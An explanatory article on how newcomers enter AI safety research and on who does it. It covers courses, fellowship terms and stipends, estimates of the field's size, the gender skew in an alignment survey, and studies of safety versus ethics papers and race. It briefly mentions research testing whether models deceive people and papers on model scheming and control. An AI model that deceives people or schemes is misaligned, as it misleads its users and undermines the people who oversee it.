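# Diversity and Newcomer Pathways in AI Safety Research

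## What AI safety research is and how people enter it

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it is technical, including alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some concerns governance, which covers the laws, standards and company policies under which people build and use AI. Universities have been slow to teach the subject, so many newcomers learn it through loosely connected online courses, short events and mentored placements. Nonprofits run most of these, and AI companies run a few.

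### What the researchers do

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places most technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. They might test whether a model can deceive people, study its inner workings to explain its behavior (interpretability), or design safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to cause harm. Most of this work is programming. Theoretical researchers prove theorems and build mathematical frameworks about systems that do not exist yet, and they have fewer jobs to choose from.

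The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as METR test those companies' models for dangerous abilities. Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have AI safety groups, and the British government runs an AI Security Institute. The work is concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, although some employers allow remote work.

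A research lead proposes projects, sets their direction and manages the team. Everyone else on the project is a contributor. "Research scientist" and "research engineer" are job titles, and people with either title can be leads or contributors. A scientist designs the studies and interprets the results, while an engineer, who often has no doctorate, builds the software and runs the experiments. In practice the two jobs overlap, and some AI companies use the title "member of technical staff" for people in many different roles.

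According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate, which takes four to six years, whereas a strong software engineer can apply for empirical contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. Lead roles therefore reflect any imbalance among people with doctorates in machine learning and mathematics. Engineering roles draw on the software industry, which is far larger and has its own imbalances.

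### How many people there are

Nobody keeps a register of people working on AI safety. The best recent count, from 2025, estimated the staff at each organisation on a list and came to about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* treats this as a probable undercount, because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and puts the true number at "a few thousand people". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the people working on misalignment alone number in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. By any of these figures, the field has grown fast since January 2023, when *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gave a total of 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000.

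Academics are the most likely to be missing from lists of safety organisations. A professor in an ordinary computer science department whose students study attacks on language models may do safety research full time and not appear on any list. Many Chinese research groups are missing too.

Company staff are also hard to count. For Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 count. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, but Anthropic still said the number was far too low.

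Estimates of the field's size depend on what counts as safety. Georgetown University researchers used a broad definition that includes bias. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put their total at about 30,000 papers over five years, too many for a few hundred people to have written.

A few thousand is the most believable figure for the field as this literature usually understands it, and 1,100 is roughly the minimum. Because there is no register of AI safety researchers, nobody can look up what share are women or live outside the United States and Britain, either. Anyone who wants to know has to count the people who answered a survey, signed a paper or applied to a programme, and each of these groups represents a different part of the field.

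### The usual route in

The standard path into technical AI safety research is an introductory course, a hackathon or personal project, a bootcamp, a mentored fellowship, and then a job. People skip steps, and an experienced engineer may go straight to a job.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that has trained over 5,000 people since 2022, teaches free online courses in small groups. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, which students can complete over six weeks or in six days. In autumn 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* announced another free introduction, on the teaching platform Coursera.

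The next step is to produce some evidence of ability. One way is to join a hackathon, a short event where small teams carry out a research project. Hackathons run by the nonprofit Apart Research last three days and take place online, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026. The other way is to do a small project with some supervision. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* takes 25 hours, includes a weekly check-in, and ends in a published write-up. It is also free, and its intended participants include software engineers.

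Bootcamps are the first step that usually requires leaving home. ML4Good lasts seven days. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that ARENA, a London programme for engineers moving into alignment, lasts four to five weeks and pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals. Newcomers must still arrange to be away from a job or family for those weeks.

A fellowship here means a paid, fixed-term research placement in which newcomers work under an experienced mentor. Organisers also use the word for unpaid, part-time online programmes, which are easier to get into. The *Roadmap* gives a success rate of about 20% at one of these, SPAR, for people who applied to three to five projects. The best-known full-time fellowship is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The terms below come from Larkin's map, except those for Anthropic, which come from the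 company's advert.

| Fellowship | Length | Place | What fellows receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $1,250 a week, housing or a housing stipend, meals, visa sponsorship |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000, food, travel support |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK | A stipend, meals, transport, visa costs |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | US, UK or Canada, remote possible | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week |

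(MATS varies its length: MATS scheduled ten weeks for autumn 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.)

These stipends are decent pay for a student but a pay cut for many engineers. MATS pays $15,000 for twelve weeks. The median software engineer in the Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, according to a figure quoted by 80,000 Hours, or about $51,000 over twelve weeks. Free housing and meals close part of that gap. Anthropic's stipend is close to the engineer's wage, but fellows must be in the US, the UK or Canada and already have the right to work there. An engineer in Nairobi without that right is ineligible, but can apply to MATS, which sponsors visas and pays less.

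Applying itself takes a lot of time. One applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on MATS alone: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS also asked for two references. The applicant didn't get an offer, which is the normal outcome, since the *Roadmap* puts the acceptance rate for summer 2026 at about 5%. Many applicants spend less time because they drop out or fail before the later stages, but applying to four or five programmes can easily take a couple of working weeks.

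The course, a project, a bootcamp and a fellowship add up to a little over four months of full-time work, but they take longer in calendar time because most programmes recruit only once or twice a year and keep applications open briefly. Anthropic is an exception and accepts applications on a rolling basis. Larkin advises newcomers to fill in expression-of-interest forms while nothing is open. Newcomers who complete all these steps still have to find a job, and 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs scarce even though the field wants more people.

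### Why the field grew out of a few networks

Many of the field's early staff, and much of its money, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. This is partly because people in the movement worried about catastrophic risks from AI when few others did, and 80,000 Hours, which grew out of EA, has publicly made the case for this concern since 2016. Semafor describes the field as tied to effective altruism and points to Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which gave over $100 million to a single research centre at Georgetown. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of 80,000 Hours.

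Online forums mattered because there were no degree courses and little else to read. Curious students taught themselves from blog posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where researchers argued in public. Universities helped students who were already at the right ones. 80,000 Hours advises people who want research experience to contact researchers directly, and says that students at a top university will find it easiest to start with researchers there.

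A community like this passes on job contacts as well as ideas. In *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, the organisers offer to share respondents' details with over 100 potential employers and co-founders. This is useful, but people who neither read the forum nor know anyone who does will probably never hear of it. Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, describes how 80,000 Hours hired a colleague who had built his own website for matching people with AI safety jobs, after someone who had seen the site recommended him. He had earned the recommendation, but he still needed someone who knew both his work and 80,000 Hours to make it.

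Employers have reason to hire through personal networks, because they want people who already understand the field and can work without much supervision, and a trusted colleague's recommendation is easily obtained evidence of both. This practice disadvantages people outside those networks, though not all equally. Among effective altruists, men are more likely than women to have discovered the movement through blogs and forums, while women are more likely to have heard of it from someone they knew. Free open courses and public lists such as Larkin's, which she wrote for people with no referral, reduce the influence of networks but don't eliminate it.

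### Where a group can drop out

If women or people from Latin America are scarce among AI safety researchers, it could be because few of them hear of the field, those who hear of it don't apply, selectors reject them, or they join and then leave. These effects multiply, so if half as many people in a group hear of the field, half as many will remain at the end even if every later stage is fair.

Hearing about AI safety is the hardest of these to study, since people who never came across the field don't appear in any programme's records. Organisers can still reach more people by advertising in new places. Applying depends on the costs above and on whether people think they could succeed. Rodriguez reports that careers advisers at 80,000 Hours see people give up "reasonably often" once they learn how much work a switch involves. A programme could lose many good candidates at this stage without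 its organisers knowing.

Selection is the best-documented step in entering the field. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, published by MATS, follows the program's summer 2026 applicants through each step of the process. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are accepted. Suppose a fellowship accepts 20 of 200 male applicants and 6 of 50 female applicants. The selection rate is 10% for men and 12% for women, but women make up only 23% of the fellows because they were only 20% of the applicants. Someone who looked only at the fellows might wrongly blame selection for an imbalance that already existed among the applicants. Equal selection rates don't prove that selection is fair, either. If only the most confident women applied, they might be stronger on average than the men and deserve a higher rate.

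There is little data on whether people who enter AI safety stay in it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, but lists as an open question how many of them work in AI safety one, two or three years later. Rejected applicants are far more numerous and even harder to track. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post, urges every organisation to send rejection letters that point people to other ways into the field, for the sensible reason that one rejection should not end a career that has barely started.

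A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what its participants would have done without it, so records of where graduates went are not enough to measure it. Suppose a course trains 40 engineers and 15 of them work in AI safety a year later. If 10 of the 15 would have entered the field anyway, the course added five people, and claiming credit for all 15 would overstate its effect threefold. Because evaluators cannot observe directly who would have entered anyway, they usually use a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. This is especially important for programmes that select the most promising applicants, who are the most likely to have entered the field without help.

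## The AE Studio survey of who works in alignment

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit technology company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 people who work on alignment. Most were under 30. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 84% were male and that men outnumbered women about nine to one. It recommends an explicit effort to recruit women, partly because the women who answered seemed to think differently from the men about what alignment is. The imbalance is almost certainly real, but the claim about women's views rests on answers from roughly a dozen women.

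### Who answered

Nearly all the respondents came from a LessWrong post, AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, which linked to a Google Form. AE Studio promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for every alignment researcher who completed the form. One reader asked whether a MATS fellow, or someone who had only taken an introductory course, would count. AE Studio replied that the form had questions about this and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part, so respondents in effect decided for themselves whether they qualified.

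The rule for donations was stricter. According to a footnote in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the original write-up, which also covers a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, only researchers with current grant funding were eligible. Ninety-three people directed $3,720 between them, so about three-quarters of the sample met the stricter test. (A few more may have qualified, because the company stopped donating for answers that arrived after 9 March.)

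The donations may have attracted some unusual respondents. Thirty-seven of the 93 people gave their $40 to AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers that was short of money at the time. One respondent later explained that they had heard of the survey in the camp's Slack channel, had filled it in mainly for the donation, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Only seven respondents reported being involved with the camp, so its members can't have dominated the sample. But who counts as a researcher still matters, because the same respondent found that about 55% of the people who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

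Another reader started the form but gave up because it was long. This reader expected the sample to be junior and not very involved in the field, since busy people wouldn't complete a long questionnaire from a company they had barely heard of. AE Studio answered that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. That is good evidence that most of them were researchers, but not that they resembled the researchers who ignored the post. The 18% who said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation would be about 22 people, which suggests that some of the organisations were very small.

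Respondents who named an employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Redwood Research and METR, but not Google DeepMind. This is a wide spread, although an organisation needed only one respondent to be listed.

### About a dozen women

Men made up 84% of respondents, so if everyone else were a woman, the ratio of men to women would be about five to one. The reported ratio of nine to one must therefore leave out anyone who gave a different answer or none. In a sample of 125, 84% is 105 men, and one woman for every nine men makes about 12 women, or just under 10% of the sample. That leaves about eight people who were neither or didn't say.

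Both published figures are rounded, so the number of women could easily be 11 or 13. AE Studio put the anonymised answers and the code of its analysis tool in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so other researchers can check the comparisons.

If the 125 respondents had been a random sample of the field, 12 women would be consistent with a true share of about 6% to 16%. But they were volunteers, and self-selection could have skewed the result more than chance. If women in the field were half as likely as men to see the post and finish the form, the survey would find about nine men for every woman even though the field had only a little over four. Some bias of this kind is likely if men find alignment through forums more often than women do, as they do with effective altruism.

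The ratio may also have been changing. In a comment on the write-up, MATS mentioned that its latest applicants had a male-to-female ratio of only 2.6 to 1, and asked whether the ratio was also lower among newcomers in the survey. AE Studio found a ratio of about five to one among respondents with less than six months' experience. Only about 30 respondents had less than a year's experience, so this newest group can't have included more than about five women, and the result is at most weak evidence of change.

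### Do women in alignment think differently?

Berg and colleagues report three differences between women and men. Women were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field. The text gives no averages or significance tests for these comparisons.

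Each of the 12 women accounts for about eight percentage points of the women's results. If six of them agreed with a statement, the 95% confidence interval for women in the field would run from 21% to 79%, without accounting for any bias from how AE Studio recruited them. Gaps between men and women are just as hard to estimate. More than 55% of all respondents wanted a more multidisciplinary field. If 55% of the men and nine of the 12 women (75%) wanted this, the confidence interval for the 20-point gap would run from about −6 to +46 points, so there might be no difference at all.

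The survey included too few women to reliably detect small gender differences in average answers on its five-point scales. With 105 men and 12 women, researchers have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, which most social scientists would call large. AE Studio describes two of the three differences it reports as slight. If "slight" means 0.2 standard deviations, a survey of this size would detect the difference about one time in ten. The company also asked dozens of questions, and splitting that many answers by gender will produce a few gaps by chance. It called the whole project exploratory and asked others to replicate it.

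The differences may still exist. MATS looked at the research interests of 719 applicants and found that women leaned towards governance and cooperative AI, and men towards working out the inner mechanisms of models. The sample is far larger and the results are roughly consistent, though an interest in a topic isn't the same as an opinion about control. MATS suggested that the difference arises because men and women tend to study different subjects at university.

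If that explanation is right, it weakens one of AE Studio's reasons for recruiting women. A programme that wanted more multidisciplinary thinking would probably get more of it by recruiting psychologists and lawyers of either sex than by recruiting women with computer science degrees. The imbalance itself is a better reason, because a field that finds nine-tenths of its researchers among half the population is probably missing capable people, although some of them may have dropped out of the pipeline long before they could have heard of alignment.

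### Politics, disciplines and intelligence

About 55% of the respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and four called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped as "Other". The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed were more uniform, with about 80% progressive and two conservatives. Berg and colleagues worry about the shortage of conservatives because policy advocacy is becoming a bigger part of AI safety. That worry seems fair, since advocates will need to persuade governments of every party.

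AE Studio aimed the survey at technical researchers. In written comments, respondents described the typical alignment researcher as having a scientific or technical background, and the community as small, insular and too easily swayed by a few leading thinkers. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field. Respondents wanted more people from fields such as cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy. Their own research interests were more conventional, strongest in model testing and interpretability and weakest in theory.

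The finding about intelligence comes from two questions. AE Studio asked respondents which single quality does most to make a person effective, then asked them to predict the community's answers. Respondents overestimated how many of their peers would choose high intelligence and underestimated how many would choose a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate or people skills. AE Studio's original write-up says that effective altruists overestimated the support for intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and that the overestimate was smaller among alignment researchers. The later version on the company's website omits the effective altruists but keeps the 2.5 figure, so readers will probably assume it describes alignment researchers.

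AE Studio interprets the results to mean that researchers consider intelligence necessary but not sufficient, and wrongly believe their colleagues think it is enough. Alternatively, people may say they value hard work and collaboration because it sounds better, but still hire for brilliance. In that case, respondents' predictions about their colleagues would be more accurate than their colleagues' own answers. Respondents did misjudge each other on less sensitive matters too. For example, most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought the community did.

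Either way, the finding matters for recruitment. If insiders think their colleagues prize brilliance above everything else, outsiders may well think so too, and a good engineer who doesn't feel brilliant might not apply. The survey provides no evidence on this because everyone who took it was already an insider.

### How the ratio compares with other counts

The closest comparison is with AI researchers in general. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning venues in 2022. Its method was much better than a forum post. The researchers randomly selected authors, reached 9,407 of them by email in May 2024, left the exact topic out of the invitation and paid each respondent $50, but only 6.2% took part.

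The 22% figure often used for women's share of the AI workforce comes from analysts who studied sources such as public professional profiles. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites it as background to a new survey. The effective altruism figure comes from the 2024 edition of the long-running EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered. The last column of the table gives a judgement about what happens if someone applies each figure to all of AI safety research, including governance.

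| Count | People who gave a gender answer | Men | Women | Likely error for AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, alignment sample | About 125 | 84% | Just under 10% | Too few women |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 502 | 85.3% | 10.4% | Too few women |
| AI workforce estimate cited by Abdulsalam and colleagues | Not a survey | – | 22% | Unclear; too many women for technical research |
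| 2024 EA Survey | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | Probably too many women |

The gender ratios in the first two rows are very similar. Dreksler and colleagues' sample had 428 men and 52 women, or about eight to one. By that standard, alignment is about as male as the rest of machine learning research, as one would expect if both recruit from the same doctoral programmes. Much of the imbalance would then arise before anyone applies for a job or a fellowship in AI safety.

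The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody knows whether the 94% of authors who didn't take part included a higher or lower share of women than those who did. Another 19 respondents preferred not to give their gender, and if all of them were women the share would rise to 14%. A sample of machine learning authors also leaves out engineers who seldom publish and most governance researchers. Women seem to be better represented in governance, judging by the interests of MATS applicants, so their share of AI safety as a whole is probably above 10%.

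The two groups look less alike in their politics. About 16% of the AI researchers placed themselves on the right half of a left–right scale, while 3% of AE Studio's respondents called themselves conservative. The questions were different, and someone just right of centre might not call themselves conservative, but alignment may well have a smaller share of conservatives than AI research as a whole.

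The workforce estimate of 22% is broader because it includes many people who work in AI without doing research. Alignment appears to do far worse than AI generally when compared with this estimate, but about the same when compared with the survey of authors. The survey is the better benchmark for technical research, though the workforce estimate may be a closer match for engineers, who may come from ordinary software jobs.

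Abdulsalam and colleagues also best illustrate how much recruitment affects a survey's sample. They advertised their survey through groups such as Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI and Queer in AI, as well as at a big machine learning conference. Of the 796 people who completed it, only 239 (30%) said they were men, whereas Dreksler and colleagues found that 85% of people in the same profession were men. Abdulsalam and colleagues say they expected to overrepresent minorities, since they wanted to compare people's experiences at work rather than measure the profession's makeup. Recruiting through a post on LessWrong can distort a sample just as badly in the opposite direction.

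The EA Survey covers the effective altruism movement, including donors, students and people who work on global poverty or animal welfare. Among its respondents, 20.2% of men and 14% of women are pursuing a research career. If those percentages hold for everyone who gave their gender, women are about 21% of the men and women pursuing research of any kind. The survey's organisers say they don't know how representative it is, and suspect that less engaged people are missing.

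Two surveys of effective altruists in the same year found slightly different gender ratios. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey, all of whom spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, were about two to one male, while the EA Survey's ratio was 2.6 to one. Chance could explain a difference of that size. The EA Survey also recorded a fall in women's share, from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3%, but the number of people who gave their gender fell by about 40% over the same period, so women may have left the movement or may only have stopped filling in the survey.

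### What a newer survey adds

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, covers a wider range of disciplines. Its 93 respondents were experts on AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Of these, 32 were technical researchers, 26 were in sociotechnical fields such as psychology and human–computer interaction, 25 were in governance and 10 were in philosophy or ethics. The technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines the least, which fits the complaints about insularity in AE Studio's survey.

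The questionnaire has no question about gender, so its results can't update the nine-to-one ratio. About 91% of the experts were in North America or Europe. Only seven worked in industry, and two described their role as engineer. The authors acknowledge that they reached too few company researchers. They probably also missed many people in the Global South, since those who can't get to an international conference are less likely to be on its lists. Dreksler and colleagues didn't depend on a conference list in that way, but only one of their 540 respondents lived in Africa and five in South America.

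There is no register of the field from which to draw names at random, so each of these surveys has the same gaps as the forum or list it started from. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. AE Studio's 125 respondents would be about a fifth of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, which is excellent coverage for a survey, but the ratio it found could still be wrong by a factor of two.

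Women most likely made up about 10% of technical alignment researchers in early 2024, or somewhat more if the forum post discouraged them from responding, and a larger share of AI safety as a whole. The largest companies and nonprofits could improve on this estimate without another survey by publishing the number of men and women on their safety teams. The main gap left would be academics and independent researchers.

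## Studies of who publishes AI safety papers and whose harms they name

Conference papers are public, so anyone can count them, including those by people who don't answer surveys. Researchers have used these papers to study how AI safety relates to AI ethics, the field concerned with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They have looked at whether people in the two fields write papers together and how often safety papers mention race. However, conference proceedings leave out blog posts, company reports and much governance work.

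### How separate safety and ethics are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept every paper that matched at least one keyword from their lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. But in a test on 225 papers, the safety list matched 41% of the papers unrelated to safety, and the ethics list matched 56% of those unrelated to ethics. A language model therefore read the remaining papers and judged whether each one's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

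The keywords also determined whether a paper was classed as safety, ethics or both. Only safety keywords appeared in 2,874 papers, only ethics keywords in 2,959, and both in 609. Some of the keyword assignments are debatable. "Explainability" and "testing" are on the safety list, while "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so someone who studies how to regulate catastrophic risks could easily count as an ethicist.

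To build the network, Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side.

The division is less stark than this figure suggests, because 51% of the authors had published papers with keywords from both lists. Co-authors share at least one paper, so a person with only safety keywords can't have a co-author with only ethics keywords. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve authors with keywords from both lists, whom the calculation somehow assigned to one side.

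Writing a paper together also makes two researchers' records more alike. If each has two papers and they wrote one of them jointly, half of each record is the same paper. Some of the 83% would therefore appear even if people chose collaborators without regard to field. The study's significance tests compare the real network with versions in which the labels or the links are random. Those versions lack this effect, so the comparison makes the real network look more divided than it is.

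The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table measures authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In any network like this, the people with the most co-authors lie on most of the shortest chains between any two groups, so the result is only weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

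The same problem affects the claim that the connections are unusually fragile. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of routes through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly more, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

The better evidence for a divide comes from counting the steps between people. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so ethicists are no closer to one another than to safety researchers. Pairs of safety researchers are the most closely connected, at 23.6%.

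The two fields are somewhat separate, but many people work in both. Roytburg and Miller suggest two old complaints keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers think worrying about human extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Some engineers think calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share benchmarks and conference tracks, with reviewers from both sides. That might also help fairness researchers who want to move into safety but know nobody there.

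### Race in safety papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute examine what the papers are about. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity and casts Black and Indigenous people as less than human. Silva and Oduro think AI safety repeats this when it treats some harms as catastrophes and others as mere bias. For example, AI companies' safety frameworks typically require action if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but most don't require action over racial discrimination (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions). The paper also follows other scholars in tracing the safety movement's ideas to eugenics, but counting papers can't test that claim.

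Before giving any results, the paper sets out three expectations and says what would refute each one.

| Expectation | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety researchers publish | It rises at machine learning and language conferences alongside safety | Three ethics conferences, with 2.5% of all papers, published 55% of the 254 papers focused on race |
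| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | They use participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do | 1.1% of safety papers used data from participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of the 254 papers used safety terms |

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They then used a second version of the model to reread the 8,374 candidates for safety and ethics and drop those in which the concern was only a side note, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. For these, the model also recorded the methods, the harms and any mention of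 race.

To check the labels, the researchers had a different company's model recode samples of the papers. Agreement between the two models was almost perfect on whether an abstract named Black communities, but only moderate on which papers to drop. One author then reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the original coding had missed four papers that named Black communities. The published count of such papers is therefore a little low.

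Safety grew from 34 accepted papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The definition of safety probably exaggerates this growth, because attacks on language models count as safety while attacks on specialised image classifiers count as reliability. As researchers moved from image classifiers to chatbots, the same sort of work began to count as safety. But the thirteenfold rise in share is far too large for this to explain all of it.

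Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only because it was an attribute in a dataset. No safety paper named Black or African-diaspora communities, compared with 77 of the ethics papers (1.8%).

Silva and Oduro conclude that all three expectations held. The expectation about conferences has the weakest support, because machine learning and language conferences published 115 of the 254 papers focused on race. The number of race-focused ethics papers also rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, slightly faster than ethics research as a whole.

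### What the absence of race means

The paper counts can't establish that few safety researchers are Black or that safety researchers don't care about Black people. Neither study recorded the authors' race, and a researcher's race doesn't determine what they study or which groups they name. For example, a Black researcher might write about how a model stores facts and name no group, and a white researcher might document bias against Black patients.

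Much of safety research concerns general properties of models. Interpretability alone accounts for 35% of the safety papers, and only 2% of the interpretability papers mention any harm to people. Of all the safety papers, 11% mention such harm, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

No safety papers name Black communities, but about 40 would if they did so as often as ethics papers do. Most of this gap arises because few safety abstracts, only 246, mention harm to people or social groups at all. Among ethics abstracts that mention such harm, at most 2.3% name Black communities, and at that rate only about six of the 246 safety abstracts would.

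The sorting rules could easily account for those six. Under these rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, so a study of how chatbots treat speakers of African American English will usually be classed as ethics. Silva and Oduro admit that their result partly follows from how they sorted the papers. They respond with three measures that they say don't depend on the labels: how often safety papers discuss race, which vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where they publish work on race.

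How often safety papers discuss race depends on which papers count as safety papers. The other two measures are better, but the vocabulary measure also has a problem because the coding treats "bias" as an ethics word, and "bias" is also the ordinary word for what many of these papers study.

The definition of safety strongly affects which papers count. Silva and Oduro compared their classifications with those of the earlier network study and found that only 27% of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety met the new definition. They classed most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

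Silva and Oduro have a stronger reply to the point about general research. Race ought to come up in the branch of safety that tests models for harmful and untrustworthy behaviour, including biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers discussed race in any depth. They also cite studies finding that toxicity filters, which were supposed to protect everyone, and even training meant to align a model can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this presented it as ethics, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers might never learn of it.

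These studies are better evidence than the count of zero because they describe actual harm from safety methods. They suggest that safety teams should check whether their methods work equally well for different groups. Doing so doesn't require every interpretability paper to name a group.

The paper also argues that what counts as a catastrophe depends on whose harm is at stake, not on how severe it is. Testing this would require knowing how often safety papers name other groups, such as women, older people or Americans. Silva and Oduro recorded communities only as part of their questions about race, so their data can't show this. If safety papers hardly ever name any group, the absence of Black communities reflects a habit of writing about models instead of people. That may still be a bad habit, but it affects every group. Catastrophes also got little attention, with only 28 of the 2,182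 papers mainly about biological risks, scheming by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or methods of controlling models that might misbehave.

### Who studies fairness and who studies other topics

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked at who writes papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Tint searched an online archive of NLP papers for 15 keywords and took the top 50 authors for each. Three keywords, "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", gave 150 authors, and the other twelve, such as "machine translation" and "speech recognition", gave 600. Tint then looked up the pronouns that people or their institutions used in public profiles and the continent where each author currently worked, but not their race.

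| | Fairness topics (150 authors) | Other topics (600 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.7% | 17.8% |
| North America | 48.0% | 40.3% |
| Europe | 39.3% | 33.0% |
| Asia | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| Oceania | 2.0% | 0% |
| Africa | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| South America | 0% | 0% |

Women were 35% of authors in the fairness topics (52 of 150) and 18% in the others (107 of 600). A search engine ranked the authors by relevance, so these aren't random samples. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point gap would be about 9 to 25 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The share of women also varied a lot between individual topics. It was 40% for both "bias" and "question answering" but only 8% for "speech recognition", though these figures are rough because each keyword had only 50 authors.

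Fairness research may be more diverse by gender, but it is hardly more global. Authors working in Asia were much less common in the fairness topics, and only two of the 750 authors worked in Africa and none in South America. The figures are based on where people work, not where they come from, so a Nigerian researcher at a Californian university counts as North American.

Tint offers several explanations for the gender gap but doesn't test them. People who have experienced unfairness may want to study it, students may follow role models who resemble them, and fairness groups may be more welcoming. Professors may also favour students like themselves, which would keep male-dominated topics male.

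None of the keywords was about AI safety, so the results apply to it only by analogy. But the AE Studio survey estimated that women are about a tenth of alignment researchers, which is closer to the figure for the other topics than to the one for fairness. If that similarity is real, safety programmes could find more women by advertising to fairness researchers. Tint would probably consider this only a partial solution, because Tint's main complaint is that the rest of the field leaves diversity to fairness research. A programme that recruited women from fairness and then assigned them all to fairness projects would have the same problem.

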